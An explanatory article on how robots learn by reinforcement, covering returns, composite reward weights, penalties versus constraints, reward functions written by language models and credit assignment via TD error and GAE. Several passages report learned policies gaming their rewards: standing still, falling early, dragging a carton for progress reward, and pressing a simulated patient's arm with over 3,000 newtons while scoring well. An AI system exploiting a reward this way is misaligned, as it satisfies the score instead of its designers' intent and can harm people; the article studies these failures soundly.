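# How robots trained by trial and error learn which actions raise their reward

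## What a robot learns from when it learns by reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to make higher rewards more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of results on physical machines, lists champion-level drone racing and the walking controllers of commercial four-legged robots among the method's successes. Newer systems fold laundry and make espresso.

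In reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies only how to score the robot's attempts, and the robot learns the movements by trial and error. This is useful for a task such as putting a peg in a hole, because almost anyone can tell whether the peg went in, but very few people could write down how hard the arm should push at each instant for every position the peg might have in the gripper.

### The learning loop

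A robot repeats one cycle many times a second. Its sensors deliver an observation, which may include camera images, joint angles and a force reading at the wrist. A rule called the policy turns the observation into an action, such as a new target position for each joint. The motors carry out the action, the world changes, and the sensors deliver the next observation. The policy is usually a neural network, a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, and learning means adjusting those numbers.

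*Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory tutorial distinguishes the state of the world, which is a complete description, from the observation, which may omit things. A robot has only observations. The camera may not show that the peg has caught on the rim of the hole, and no camera shows friction directly. Two situations that need different actions can therefore give the policy the same observation.

A policy may assign one fixed action to each observation, or it may assign a probability to every possible action and choose one at random according to those probabilities. Random policies are useful for learning because a robot that always takes the same action in a given situation gets no evidence about the alternatives.

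A trial is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Researchers call this an episode or rollout. The robot can receive reward at every step or only at the end. The learning algorithm uses the recorded observations, actions and rewards to change the policy, and the robot tries again with the new policy.

The change need not happen while the robot is moving. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a system from the company Physical Intelligence that learns in batches:

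1. The robot attempts the task many times with a fixed policy, and a person labels each trial as a success or a failure. An expert may take over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. The new trials join all the data that the team has already collected for the task.
3. Training on the enlarged collection produces a new policy, which goes back onto the robot.

The team could repeat the cycle, though one round often brought a significant improvement. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, notes that working in rounds lets engineers check each new policy before the next one builds on it.

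### From reward to return

A single reward covers a single step, and a step that looks bad on its own may be worth taking. Grasping the peg slowly costs time, but the better grip may pay off later. The learner therefore tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole trial:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) sets how much weight later rewards get. With $\gamma=1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately and as about 0.37 if it comes a hundred steps later.

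OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting. The first is that people ordinarily prefer to get something now rather than later. The second is that the sum of rewards in a task without a fixed end may grow without limit, whereas the discounted sum is finite under reasonable conditions. The second reason does not apply to a trial with a fixed end.

The choice of $\gamma$ has large effects on a robot because the steps are so short. The arms that Amin and colleagues used receive 50 commands a second, and a double espresso counts as a success if the robot finishes it within 200 seconds, or up to 10,000 commands. If each command counted as a step and $\gamma$ were 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end would shrink to a number with more than forty zeros after the decimal point, which would give the robot almost no incentive to finish the coffee. Amin and colleagues use no discount.

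Their reward is −1 for every step before the last. The last step brings 0 if the trial succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. A success after 4,000 steps returns −4,000 and one after 6,000 steps returns −6,000, so faster successes score higher. Without the large penalty, a robot that ended the trial by dropping the cup after 500 steps would score −500, higher than either success.

There is one more complication, which is chance. The same policy can insert the peg on Monday and jam it on Tuesday, because the peg lay slightly differently or because the policy drew a different action. What the learner ultimately tries to raise is therefore the expected return, the average over all the trials that a policy might produce:

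$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[G(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is a trial that it produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The algorithm has to estimate this average from individual trials, each of which yields a single return determined partly by luck. Most algorithms also use two other estimates, the value function (a learned prediction of the return still to come from a given situation) and the advantage (how much better an action is in that situation than the policy's average).

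### How this differs from demonstrations and hand-written rules

Learning from rewards is only one way to get a policy, and for many tasks it is not the best one. The oldest alternative is for an engineer to write the policy by hand. To make an arm insert a part into a hole, for example, the engineer measures where the hole is, programs a path to it, and sets a force limit at which the arm stops. This works well when parts arrive in the same place every time. It gets harder when the input is a camera image or the contact forces are difficult to model. Tang and colleagues think reinforcement learning is promising for tasks that conventional control and planning cannot handle effectively.

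The other alternative is imitation. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records each observation and the action the person chose. Training then makes the policy more likely to pick the recorded action when it receives a similar observation. Engineers call this behavioural cloning. It needs no reward or trial and error, and it can produce a competent policy from good recordings.

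*Physical AI* describes two well-known weaknesses of imitation. The first is that an expert's recordings mostly contain the situations that experts get into. If the policy makes a small error, such as holding the peg two millimetres off centre, the next observation differs slightly from anything in the recordings. The next action is then likely to be slightly worse and lead to an even less familiar observation, so the errors compound. One remedy is to let the policy run, ask a person for the right action in the situations where it went wrong, and add these corrections to the training data.

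The second weakness of behavioural cloning, which more demonstrations do not fix, is that it trains a robot only to match the recorded actions. Completion time, energy use, precision and the long-run rate of success affect the training only as far as the demonstrators happened to be quick, economical and precise. Amin and colleagues state that an imitating policy performs, at best, as well as its demonstrations.

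A reward scores the outcome, regardless of how a person would have done the task. A robot can therefore discover a faster motion than any in the recordings, and it can learn from its own failures. But this takes many trials, which on physical machines are slow, wear out equipment and are sometimes dangerous. *Physical AI* therefore concludes that imitation and deterministic control may be the better choice where the procedure is stable, the demonstrations cover it and performance is already good enough.

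### Where current robots start

Robots that handle objects now often learn first by imitation and then by reward. The usual starting point is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the red ball in the blue bin" and outputs robot movements. To build one, engineers take a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet and train it further on robot data. They hope its general knowledge of objects and words will carry over to physical tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys these models, starting with the first, RT-2, and describes training on large amounts of data. For example, π0, an ancestor of π∗0.6, was trained on about 10,000 hours of teleoperated robot data.

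The default way to adapt a VLA to a new task is still to collect more demonstrations on the target robot. Kadam and Parsa add that reinforcement learning from a robot's own deployment has recently become practical at scale. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, likewise reports that VLAs are the leading approach, that most of the data comes from recordings of human operators, and that reinforcement learning on top of them is advancing quickly. It is less clear whether specialised robot models will keep their lead. On the first day of that conference, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on a benchmark for controlling two robot arms, far above many of the specialised models.

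Amin and colleagues used reward to improve a robot model that had first learned by imitation. They pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, adapted it to each task with further demonstrations, and then ran trials with reward. On espresso making and a varied laundry task, the full method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

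These are a company's results on its own system, and the gains come from autonomous trials and human corrections together, so not all of them can be attributed to reward. Amin and colleagues still give a reason to think reward matters a good deal. They argue that corrections fix large mistakes, but that even an expert who takes over in the middle of a task can do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. Their reward subtracts 1 for every step, so it directly favors speed.

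According to Tang and colleagues, developers of four-legged robots typically trained the early walking policies in simulation and then put them on the real robot without further training. Falls in simulation don't damage the robot, and a computer can simulate many of them at once. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have all reported using reinforcement learning in their robots' controllers.

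Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using the same approach to teach two-legged robots to walk. The company reports that it trained a single policy on thousands of simulated humanoids in parallel, each with somewhat different physical properties, and collected years' worth of simulated experience in a few hours. Figure says the policy then worked on its real robots without additional tuning, and it shows ten of them walking with the same network.

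Human demonstrations can also form part of the reward. A policy that learns to walk from reward alone may settle on a gait that looks nothing like a person's, so Figure rewards its simulated robots for matching recorded human walking, as well as for keeping to the commanded speed, saving power and staying upright when pushed. In real systems, then, learning from examples and learning from reward are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

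### A peg, a hole and four returns

Real policies choose among continuous movements thousands of times per trial, which makes it hard to follow how they learn. Suppose instead that an arm has to put a peg in a hole and makes only two decisions. It first grasps the peg, either straight or tilted, and then pushes, either gently or hard.

The robot receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Choosing the straight grasp subtracts 0.1, because the arm takes extra time to line itself up. A hard push subtracts 0.3, because high forces can damage the parts. Later rewards count as much as immediate ones. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

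| Grasp | Push | Chance of success | Time cost | Force cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | Gentle | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | **0.7** |
| Straight | Hard | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.5** |
| Tilted | Gentle | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | **0.1** |
| Tilted | Hard | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | **0.0** |

Each expected return is the chance of success times the reward of 1, minus the costs. For the straight grasp and the hard push, that gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5. A policy that picks both actions by coin toss chooses each row's pair of actions a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 0.325. The best policy always grasps straight and pushes gently, for an expected return of 0.7.

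The problem would be trivial if the robot had the table, but it has only single trials, which can mislead badly. A straight grasp with a gentle push returns 0.9 when it works and −0.1 when it doesn't, but never its average of 0.7. A tilted grasp with a gentle push is one of the two worst combinations, yet it returns 1.0 on the rare trials when the peg slips in. That is the highest return possible in a single trial, because this combination incurs no costs.

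This toy case already shows two difficulties of learning by reward. Suppose that the arm grasps straight, pushes hard, succeeds and receives 0.6. The straight grasp helped a great deal and the hard push lowered the expected return, but the robot gets one number for the pair, so it can't tell from this trial which action earned the reward. Learning also takes many trials. Even with only four combinations, trying each once could easily rank the wrong one first.

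A robot that learns by reward can end up doing something nobody intended. The straight grasp with the hard push gets the peg into the hole most often, with a success rate of 0.9. Because a hard push carries a penalty of 0.3, a learner that maximises this return will settle on the gentle push, which fails twice as often, in one trial out of five. That is the right choice if a hard push really is as harmful as the penalty implies, but the robot will learn the gentle push even if the engineer picked 0.3 without much thought.

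## The composite reward: several aims in one number

In the peg example, a single return already covers three aims: getting the peg in, working quickly and not pushing too hard. Most robot rewards combine aims in the same way. The designer scores each aim separately, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n$$

Each $r_i$ is a term, such as the force at the wrist, and $w_i$ is its weight. A negative weight makes the term a penalty. In the peg example, success has a weight of 1, the slower straight grasp has −0.1, and the hard push has −0.3.

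The learner needs a single number because it has to rank policies. If one policy is faster and another is gentler, their ranking depends on the weights given to speed and gentleness, and no amount of data about the two policies can settle it without those weights.

### The usual terms

A reward can be very short. *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trains simulated arms to insert a peg with just two terms:

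$$r_t=10\,(1-\tanh(45\,d_t))+60\,s_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance from the tip of the peg to its goal, and $s_t$ is 1 when the peg is in and 0 otherwise. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows. If the distance is in metres, the first term is about 0.2 at five centimetres, about 6 at one centimetre and 10 at the goal. This term is a shaping reward, an extra reward for getting closer. The formula does not include force, so two arms that follow the same path to the goal get the same reward, however hard they press.

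Most rewards have more terms than this. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for training humanoid robots with rewards of 9 to 22 terms, depending on the task. It recommends sorting the terms into task (what to achieve), style (how the movement should look) and regularisation (what to avoid).

The task terms usually dominate. For an arm, the main term may be a bonus for success. A walking robot has no moment of success, so it earns reward at every time step for tracking, which means matching a commanded speed or a recorded motion. The tracking reward usually follows a bell curve, with its maximum at zero error and smaller values as the error grows.

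Energy terms penalise motor torque, power or large actions. Smoothness terms penalise the difference between one action and the next, because real motors cannot follow rapid, jerky commands. Zhao and colleagues warn that heavy damping in a simulator can hide this problem until the policy runs on the real robot. *OIL* (2026), which uses a humanoid that handles objects, gives smoothness and arm power a weight of 0.1 each and unwanted collisions a weight of 0.5.

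Contact force is harder to score, because a peg cannot enter a tight hole without touching it. *HydroShear* (2026), which trains robots on simulated touch, penalises contact force in its insertion tasks but does not penalise contact while the peg is going in. The equivalent problem for walking robots is a heavy footfall, and *SSR* (2026) penalises the speed at which a humanoid's feet hit the ground.

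The last common kind of term discourages falling, either through a one-time penalty when the robot falls or a small reward for every step it stays up. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a survival reward of 1.0 per step, equal to the reward for perfectly matching the positions of a recorded motion.

### A walking reward, term by term

*Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists every term and weight of the reward behind its walking controller:

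| Term | What it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Linear velocity | Match to the commanded forward and sideways speed | 2.0 |
| Angular velocity | Match to the commanded turning speed | 1.0 |
| Gait | Feet moving in the intended rhythm | 0.75 |
| Foot clearance | Height of the feet relative to a target | 1.0 |
| Action smoothness | Change since the previous action | −0.15 |
| Action rate | Size of the action | −0.125 |
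| Base motion | Rolling and pitching of the body | −2.0 |
| Base orientation | Tilt of the body | −5.0 |
| Foot orientation | Tilt of the feet | −5.0 |
| Foot slippage | Speed of a foot while it touches the ground | −2.0 |
| Joint torque | Effort of the motors | −0.002 |
| Joint velocity | Speed of the joints | −0.002 |
| Joint acceleration | Sudden changes in joint speed | −0.000025 |
| Joint deviation | Distance of the joints from their default pose | −0.125 |
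| Joint position limit | Number of joints at or past their limit | −10.0 |
| Termination | Contact by an arm, the body or the head | −10.0 |

Only the two velocity terms describe the robot's task. The gait and clearance terms describe how its walk should look, and the twelve penalties discourage ways of walking that would waste power, wear out the joints or end in a fall.

The terms have different units, so a term's importance depends on its weight multiplied by its typical size, not on the weight alone. A joint acceleration can run into the hundreds, while a tilt reading stays below 1. Under these weights, an acceleration of 400 subtracts 0.01 from the reward and a tilt reading of 0.1 subtracts 0.5. The joint limit penalty is very large by this measure. A single joint at its limit for one step subtracts more than two steps of perfect walking add.

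### Weights are exchange rates

A weight states how much of one thing the designer would give up for another. In the peg example, call the force penalty $w$ and leave everything else as it was. After a straight grasp, the gentle push succeeds with probability 0.8 and the hard push with probability 0.9. The time cost is the same for both, so the hard push is better if

$$0.9-w>0.8,\quad\text{that is, if } w<0.1$$

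After a tilted grasp the chances are 0.1 and 0.3, so the hard push is better if $w<0.2$.

| Force penalty | Best push after a straight grasp | Best push after a tilted grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Hard | Hard |
| Between 0.1 and 0.2 | Gentle | Hard |
| Above 0.2 | Gentle | Gentle |

After a straight grasp, ten hard pushes gain one extra insertion on average. The engineer therefore has to decide whether ten hard pushes do more harm than one failed insertion. Choosing between a weight of 0.05 and 0.3 is the same decision, but most people would find it much easier to think about in terms of pushes and insertions.

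The table also shows that a policy responds unevenly to changes in its reward weights. When the force penalty rises from 0.11 to 3, the arm still pushes gently, and it still grasps straight because the straight grasp is better at any force penalty. But lowering the penalty from 0.11 to 0.09 makes the arm always push hard.

Multiplying every weight by the same factor does not change which policy is best, but it can disrupt training because learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards. When Zhao and colleagues multiplied a walking reward by 100, they recovered nearly the original performance only with a method that rescales rewards automatically during training.

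Adding the same amount to the reward at every step is riskier, at least when the robot can end a trial early. The espresso robot needed a large penalty for failure because it could otherwise have lost less reward by dropping the cup early. Such a penalty can still be too small. A clumsy walker that loses 0.5 per step with 100 steps to go will lose 50 if it keeps walking, so it does better to throw itself on the floor if the penalty for falling is only 10. Zhao and colleagues describe the symptom as an average trial length that collapses to almost nothing.

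A larger penalty for falling fixes this for a while, but the right size depends on the task and shifts during training. Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin, in a talk on getting walking policies to work on real robots, prefers a bonus for staying alive that keeps the total positive from the start. When the robot falls, Zhao and colleagues instead give it the return that its value function predicts for carrying on, minus a fixed 5, so that falling always looks somewhat worse than continuing. In five training runs on standing up from the floor, this led to fewer bad endings than a hand-tuned penalty and much less variation between runs. The method relies on the value function, though, and Zhao and colleagues caution that bad predictions can feed back into the training.

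### What the sum hides

Very different trials can have the same score. With a force penalty of 0.1, an arm that grasps the peg straight, pushes gently and succeeds receives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An arm that grasps the peg at a tilt and forces it in also receives 0.9. The reward therefore doesn't steer the learner toward either trial, and an engineer who looks only at the returns can't tell them apart.

*InsertAnything* (2026) measured how much this can lower the success rate in a simulated insertion task. One reward scored the peg by its three-dimensional distance from the target, which merges the sideways and height errors into a single number. A peg beside the hole at the right height is quite close to the target by that measure, and policies that failed to enter the hole put the peg there. In one comparison, on a six-sided peg, the merged reward had a final success rate of 0%. A version that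 introduced the task in two stages reached 45.9%, and a reward that kept the sideways and height errors separate reached 70.8%.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids adding the terms together. It looks for a set of policies, each of which can improve on one aim only by doing worse on another, and a person then picks from the set. In the peg example, if time, force and success are separate aims, all four combinations belong to the set. Even the tilted grasp with the hard push belongs, because it is faster than either straight grasp and succeeds more often than the tilted gentle one. The person therefore still has to decide how much saving time matters compared with force and success.

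*SSR* groups its reward terms into locomotion, foothold and style, learns a separate value function for each group, and combines the resulting advantages with weights of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.2. This allows an action's effect on footing to be evaluated separately from its effect on style, but the designer still has to choose the three weights.

### Why a robot may learn to stand still

Because the reward is a sum, a robot can also collect the easy part and skip the hard part. Early in training, it fails at the task itself but can get perfect scores for energy and smoothness by staying still.

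Suppose the peg arm can also do nothing, for a return of 0, and that at the start of training every chance of success is a tenth of its later value. The straight grasp with the gentle push now returns 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02 on average, and the tilted grasp with the gentle push returns 0.01. The hard push returns −0.31 after a straight grasp and −0.27 after a tilted one. An arm that chooses among these four at random loses about 0.15 per trial, so it does better by not moving. But if it stops moving, it never learns the skill that would return 0.7 under the same reward. Doing nothing is then a local optimum, a policy that returns more than any similar policy but much less than a very different one.

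Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, tested how often this kind of thing happens. They took 15 simulated control tasks and split the reward in two:

$$r=r_{\text{base}}+w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

The base reward scores the task and the auxiliary reward penalises large actions. With $w$ at 0.5 or 1, two standard algorithms sometimes failed to learn the task at all, for example when a simulated walker had to run. In those cases most of the score came from the auxiliary term, which a robot can satisfy by hardly acting. The penalty did little harm on other tasks, such as balancing a pole, which takes only small actions anyway.

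As a remedy, Freitag and colleagues train the policy on the base reward alone until it has more or less learned the task, then switch to the full reward. This matched or beat ordinary training on nearly every task. They also tried it on a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal while keeping to a set speed, staying near a planned path and accelerating gently. As the weight on these extra aims rose, ordinary training reached the goal less often, while the better of the two staged versions kept a high success rate at every weight. The results come from four runs per setting, all in simulation. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier study of autonomous trucks that found staged rewards largely ineffective, so the method may not help everywhere.

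Still, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) start with weak penalties and strengthen them as the simulated humanoid stays up for longer. They report that this makes exploration considerably simpler.

The easy term can be something other than energy. Menlo's *From walking to flipping* (2026) describes how the company taught a simulated two-armed robot to flip cartons on a moving conveyor belt. The first reward function rewarded the robot for being near the carton, so the robot first learned to move beside the carton and stay there.

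### Penalties and limits

A penalty subtracts from the reward each time an unwanted event happens, so the best policy will still include the event wherever the gain is larger than the penalty. Designers can instead use a constraint, which limits the event and has the learner raise the rest of the reward using only policies that stay within that limit.

The two lead to different behaviour. Let the peg arm always grasp straight, and let $p$ be the share of trials in which it pushes hard. Its success rate is $0.8+0.1p$. With a force penalty of $w$, its expected return is

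$$0.7+(0.1-w)\,p$$

The best $p$ is 1 if $w$ is below 0.1 and 0 if $w$ is above 0.1. Suppose the factory can tolerate a hard push in one trial out of five. No value of $w$ makes $p = 0.2$ the single best choice, because when $w$ is exactly 0.1, every value of $p$ scores the same. A constraint that $p$ must not exceed 0.2 does produce that policy, with a success rate of 0.82.

The other argument for constraints is that engineers often know what limit to set but not how much weight to give a penalty. A supplier can tell them, for example, what force will crack a connector. *A Visual Reinforcement Learning-Based Separate Primitive Policy for Peg-in-Hole Tasks* (2025) uses a threshold of 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram object, to deter aggressive pushing. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026), too much force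 breaks the peg and the attempt fails. A limit in newtons also keeps its meaning when someone adds another term to the reward, unlike a penalty's weight.

But constraints have problems too. A limit doesn't reward the robot for staying well below it, so 14.9 newtons is as good as 2. A limit on average force permits an occasional disastrous push. If the limit is too strict for the task, no policy satisfies it. One common training method raises a penalty weight while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise. This automates the choice of weight, but the robot can still break the limit while it learns.

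Ruling out a violation entirely requires a limit outside the reward. Seo and colleagues do a version of this by restricting the target positions that the policy can send to each joint, based on the joint's physical range. They did this to stabilize training, and it reduced the tuning they had to do. They advise removing the restriction if it keeps the robot from producing enough torque, so a hard limit can also reduce performance.

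*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its penalty is zero until the force comes within a set margin of the limit, then grows smoothly. The formula measures force as a fraction of the limit, so the penalty adjusts automatically when a new part has a different limit. This seems better than an ordinary penalty for forces that would break something. For energy or smoothness, where every small improvement helps and no particular value is disastrous, an ordinary penalty is simpler and sufficient.

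### How designers choose the weights

Practitioners mostly guess at a reward, train a policy, watch what it does and guess again. Morgenstein calls reward tuning an art and says he did not derive the set of rewards he now uses everywhere from first principles. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 92% of practitioners tuned rewards by hand and 89% reported that their rewards were suboptimal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the process as laborious and error-prone even for experts, and cites a 2023 paper by Serena Booth and colleagues on the perils of designing rewards by trial and error.

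As a rule of thumb, Morgenstein gives the task terms large positive weights and the penalties much smaller ones, so the policy learns most of the behaviour first and refines it later in response to the penalties. He also trains for two to five times longer than seems necessary, because the total reward levels off well before the motion becomes smooth.

The number of terms also matters, because each new term has to be balanced against all the others. Menlo had this problem when it trained a robot to flip cartons. After the robot parked beside the carton, the engineers changed the reward, and the next policy shoved the carton over without grasping it. They changed the reward again, and the robot dragged the carton slowly along the belt to collect reward for progress. By the end of a week the reward had eighteen terms, and the robot still hadn't flipped a carton cleanly. The engineers then rebuilt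 the reward around the stages of the task, with bonuses of 20 for the flip, 40 for a stable release and 100 for final success, plus a small bonus for resembling one human demonstration. That version worked in simulation, but Menlo had not yet tried it on a real robot.

Seo and colleagues go further and add a term only if training fails without it. They note that walking rewards often have more than twenty terms. Theirs has fewer than ten, and it produced walking policies for two different humanoids. A short reward is also quick to tune. Their training takes 15 minutes on one graphics card, so a designer can try many sets of weights in a day.

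### Rewards written by language models

Designers create rewards mostly by trial and error, so a program can do much of the work. Usually, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several candidate rewards as short computer programs. The computer trains a policy on each, scores the policies and returns the results to the language model, which revises the best reward. Researchers call this loop iterative reward design. The best-known system is Eureka, from 2023.

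*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka in which the language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the best one trained a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst trained one that never succeeded.

Eureka revises its rewards using numbers alone, so it can miss differences in behaviour that produce similar scores. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that had to push a package gently to a target but threw it when trained with Eureka's reward. The paper's system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model watch videos of each policy, score every subtask and describe what went wrong. It runs for five rounds with four or eight candidates in each.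 On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA reached a success rate of 0.90 and was the only method to solve the hardest one, plugging in a charger. On four humanoid tasks, it succeeded about as often as Eureka, and another AI model that watched videos judged that it followed the instructions more closely.

Sadikoglu and colleagues' system keeps every past reward in a tree with the behaviour it produced, so it can return to an earlier design when a revision makes things worse. They compared it with five other methods, all using the same language model to write rewards. For a four-legged robot asked to trot, it scored 86.8% on a measure of correct movement, against 79.6% for Eureka. On two unusual gaits for a simulated ant, other methods scored higher. People who compared videos preferred its results in 51% to 63% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference.

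*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides a more independent test because it runs six published methods under the same conditions. REvolve did best overall, and the other five performed surprisingly similarly. The study then tried 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped, including keeping the best policy seen during training instead of the last one. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. According to the study, this is probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

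Two of the researchers also watched the policies. On one set of humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is very few, but some of the failures are clear without raters. In one simulated care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

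## Credit assignment: which action earned the reward

Credit assignment means working out, from the records of a robot's trials, how much each action contributed to the return. It is needed because even a carefully weighted reward is a single number, which doesn't identify the action that produced it.

"Contributed" has an exact meaning here. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return still to come if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The value $V(s)$ is the same average when the policy chooses this action too. The advantage is the difference between them:

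$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Suppose the peg arm makes both of its decisions by coin toss, so its expected return at the start is 0.325. Anyone who knows the chances of success can then calculate every advantage:

| Situation | Action | $Q$ | $V$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | Straight grasp | 0.6 | 0.325 | **+0.275** |
| Start | Tilted grasp | 0.05 | 0.325 | **−0.275** |
| After a straight grasp | Gentle push | 0.8 | 0.7 | **+0.1** |
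| After a straight grasp | Hard push | 0.6 | 0.7 | **−0.1** |
| After a tilted grasp | Gentle push | 0.1 | 0.05 | **+0.05** |
| After a tilted grasp | Hard push | 0.0 | 0.05 | **−0.05** |

The gentle push after a straight grasp has a $Q$ of 0.8, although the whole trial returns 0.7 on average. The difference is the 0.1 penalty for lining up the arm, which $Q$ excludes because it came before the push and no later action can change it.

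The learner doesn't know the chances of success, so it has to estimate the last column from trials. This is hard partly because a bad grasp may only show up later, when the push fails. It is also hard because a robot makes many choices at once, such as a position for each joint, and receives one reward for all of them.

### Splitting a return between two steps

In one unlucky trial, the arm grasps the peg straight, pushes hard and jams it, although this pair of actions works nine times out of ten. The return is −0.4, made up of −0.1 for time and −0.3 for force.

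The simplest rule credits every action with the whole return:

$$c_t=G$$

Both actions get −0.4. Over many trials, though, straight grasps average 0.6 and tilted ones 0.05, so the better grasp does get more reward. The learner needs many trials because each trial's reward also depends on everything else that happened, and those other effects have to average out.

Some of that noise is easy to remove, because an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. The learner can count only the rewards from step $t$ onwards:

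$$c_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k$$

The push now gets −0.3, because the time cost belongs to the grasp. The grasp still gets −0.4.

A positive return isn't necessarily a good one. A straight grasp with a hard push returns 0.6 when it works, but the learner can't tell whether that is good without a comparison. It therefore subtracts a baseline $b$, usually some kind of average, from the return. If the baseline is the starting value of 0.325 and the credit is based on the whole return, both actions in the failed trial get −0.4 − 0.325 = −0.725. This crude method gives the grasp credit with the wrong sign in 17.5% of all trials, either because a straight grasp came before a failure or because a tilted one came before a lucky success.

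A single average is a poor comparison for the push, though. Once the arm has a straight grip on the peg, it should expect 0.7, not 0.325. A value function supplies a separate baseline for each situation:

$$c_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k-V(s_t)$$

The push gets −0.3 − 0.7 = −1.0, and the grasp still gets −0.725 because the learner scores the grasp by what happened after the push.

The value function can fix that too. Instead of waiting for the end of the trial, the learner can judge the grasp by the situation it led to. This gives the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

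$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

For the straight grasp, this is −0.1 + 0.7 − 0.325 = +0.275. The grasp took a little time but left the arm in a much better state, and the later failure no longer counts against it. The push ends the trial, so there is no later value to add and its error stays at −1.0. The two errors add up to the same shortfall as before, −0.725, but it is now divided almost correctly between the two actions.

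| Rule | Straight grasp | Hard push |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole return | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Later rewards only | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Whole return minus 0.325 | −0.725 | −0.725 |
| Later rewards minus the value function | −0.725 | −1.0 |
| TD error | **+0.275** | **−1.0** |

The −1.0 still overstates how bad the hard push was. When a hard push after a straight grasp succeeds, its credit is 1 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 0. Nine results of 0 and one of −1.0 average −0.1, which is the true advantage, so the other −0.9 in this trial is bad luck. The value function can't remove that luck because it came after the last decision, so the robot needs more trials to average it out.

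The arm must also learn the value function itself. One way is to train a network to predict the returns that actually followed each situation, which researchers call a Monte Carlo estimate. Another is to move each prediction a little in the direction of its own TD error:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. This update lets the learner use data from a trial before the trial ends, but it trains one prediction on another, which may be wrong.

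### Blending short and long estimates

The TD error credits the grasp correctly only because the value of 0.7 is correct. Early in training, the value function is wrong. If it still predicts 0 everywhere, the straight grasp gets a TD error of −0.1 and the tilted grasp gets 0, so the arm learns to tilt. More trials don't help until the value function improves, because the credit is wrong in the same direction every time. Credit based on the full return would be noisier but right on average.

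Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two. It adds up the TD errors from step $t$ onwards and shrinks the later ones:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, only the immediate TD error counts. At 1, the sum equals future rewards minus the value function. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup as standard in several widely used algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

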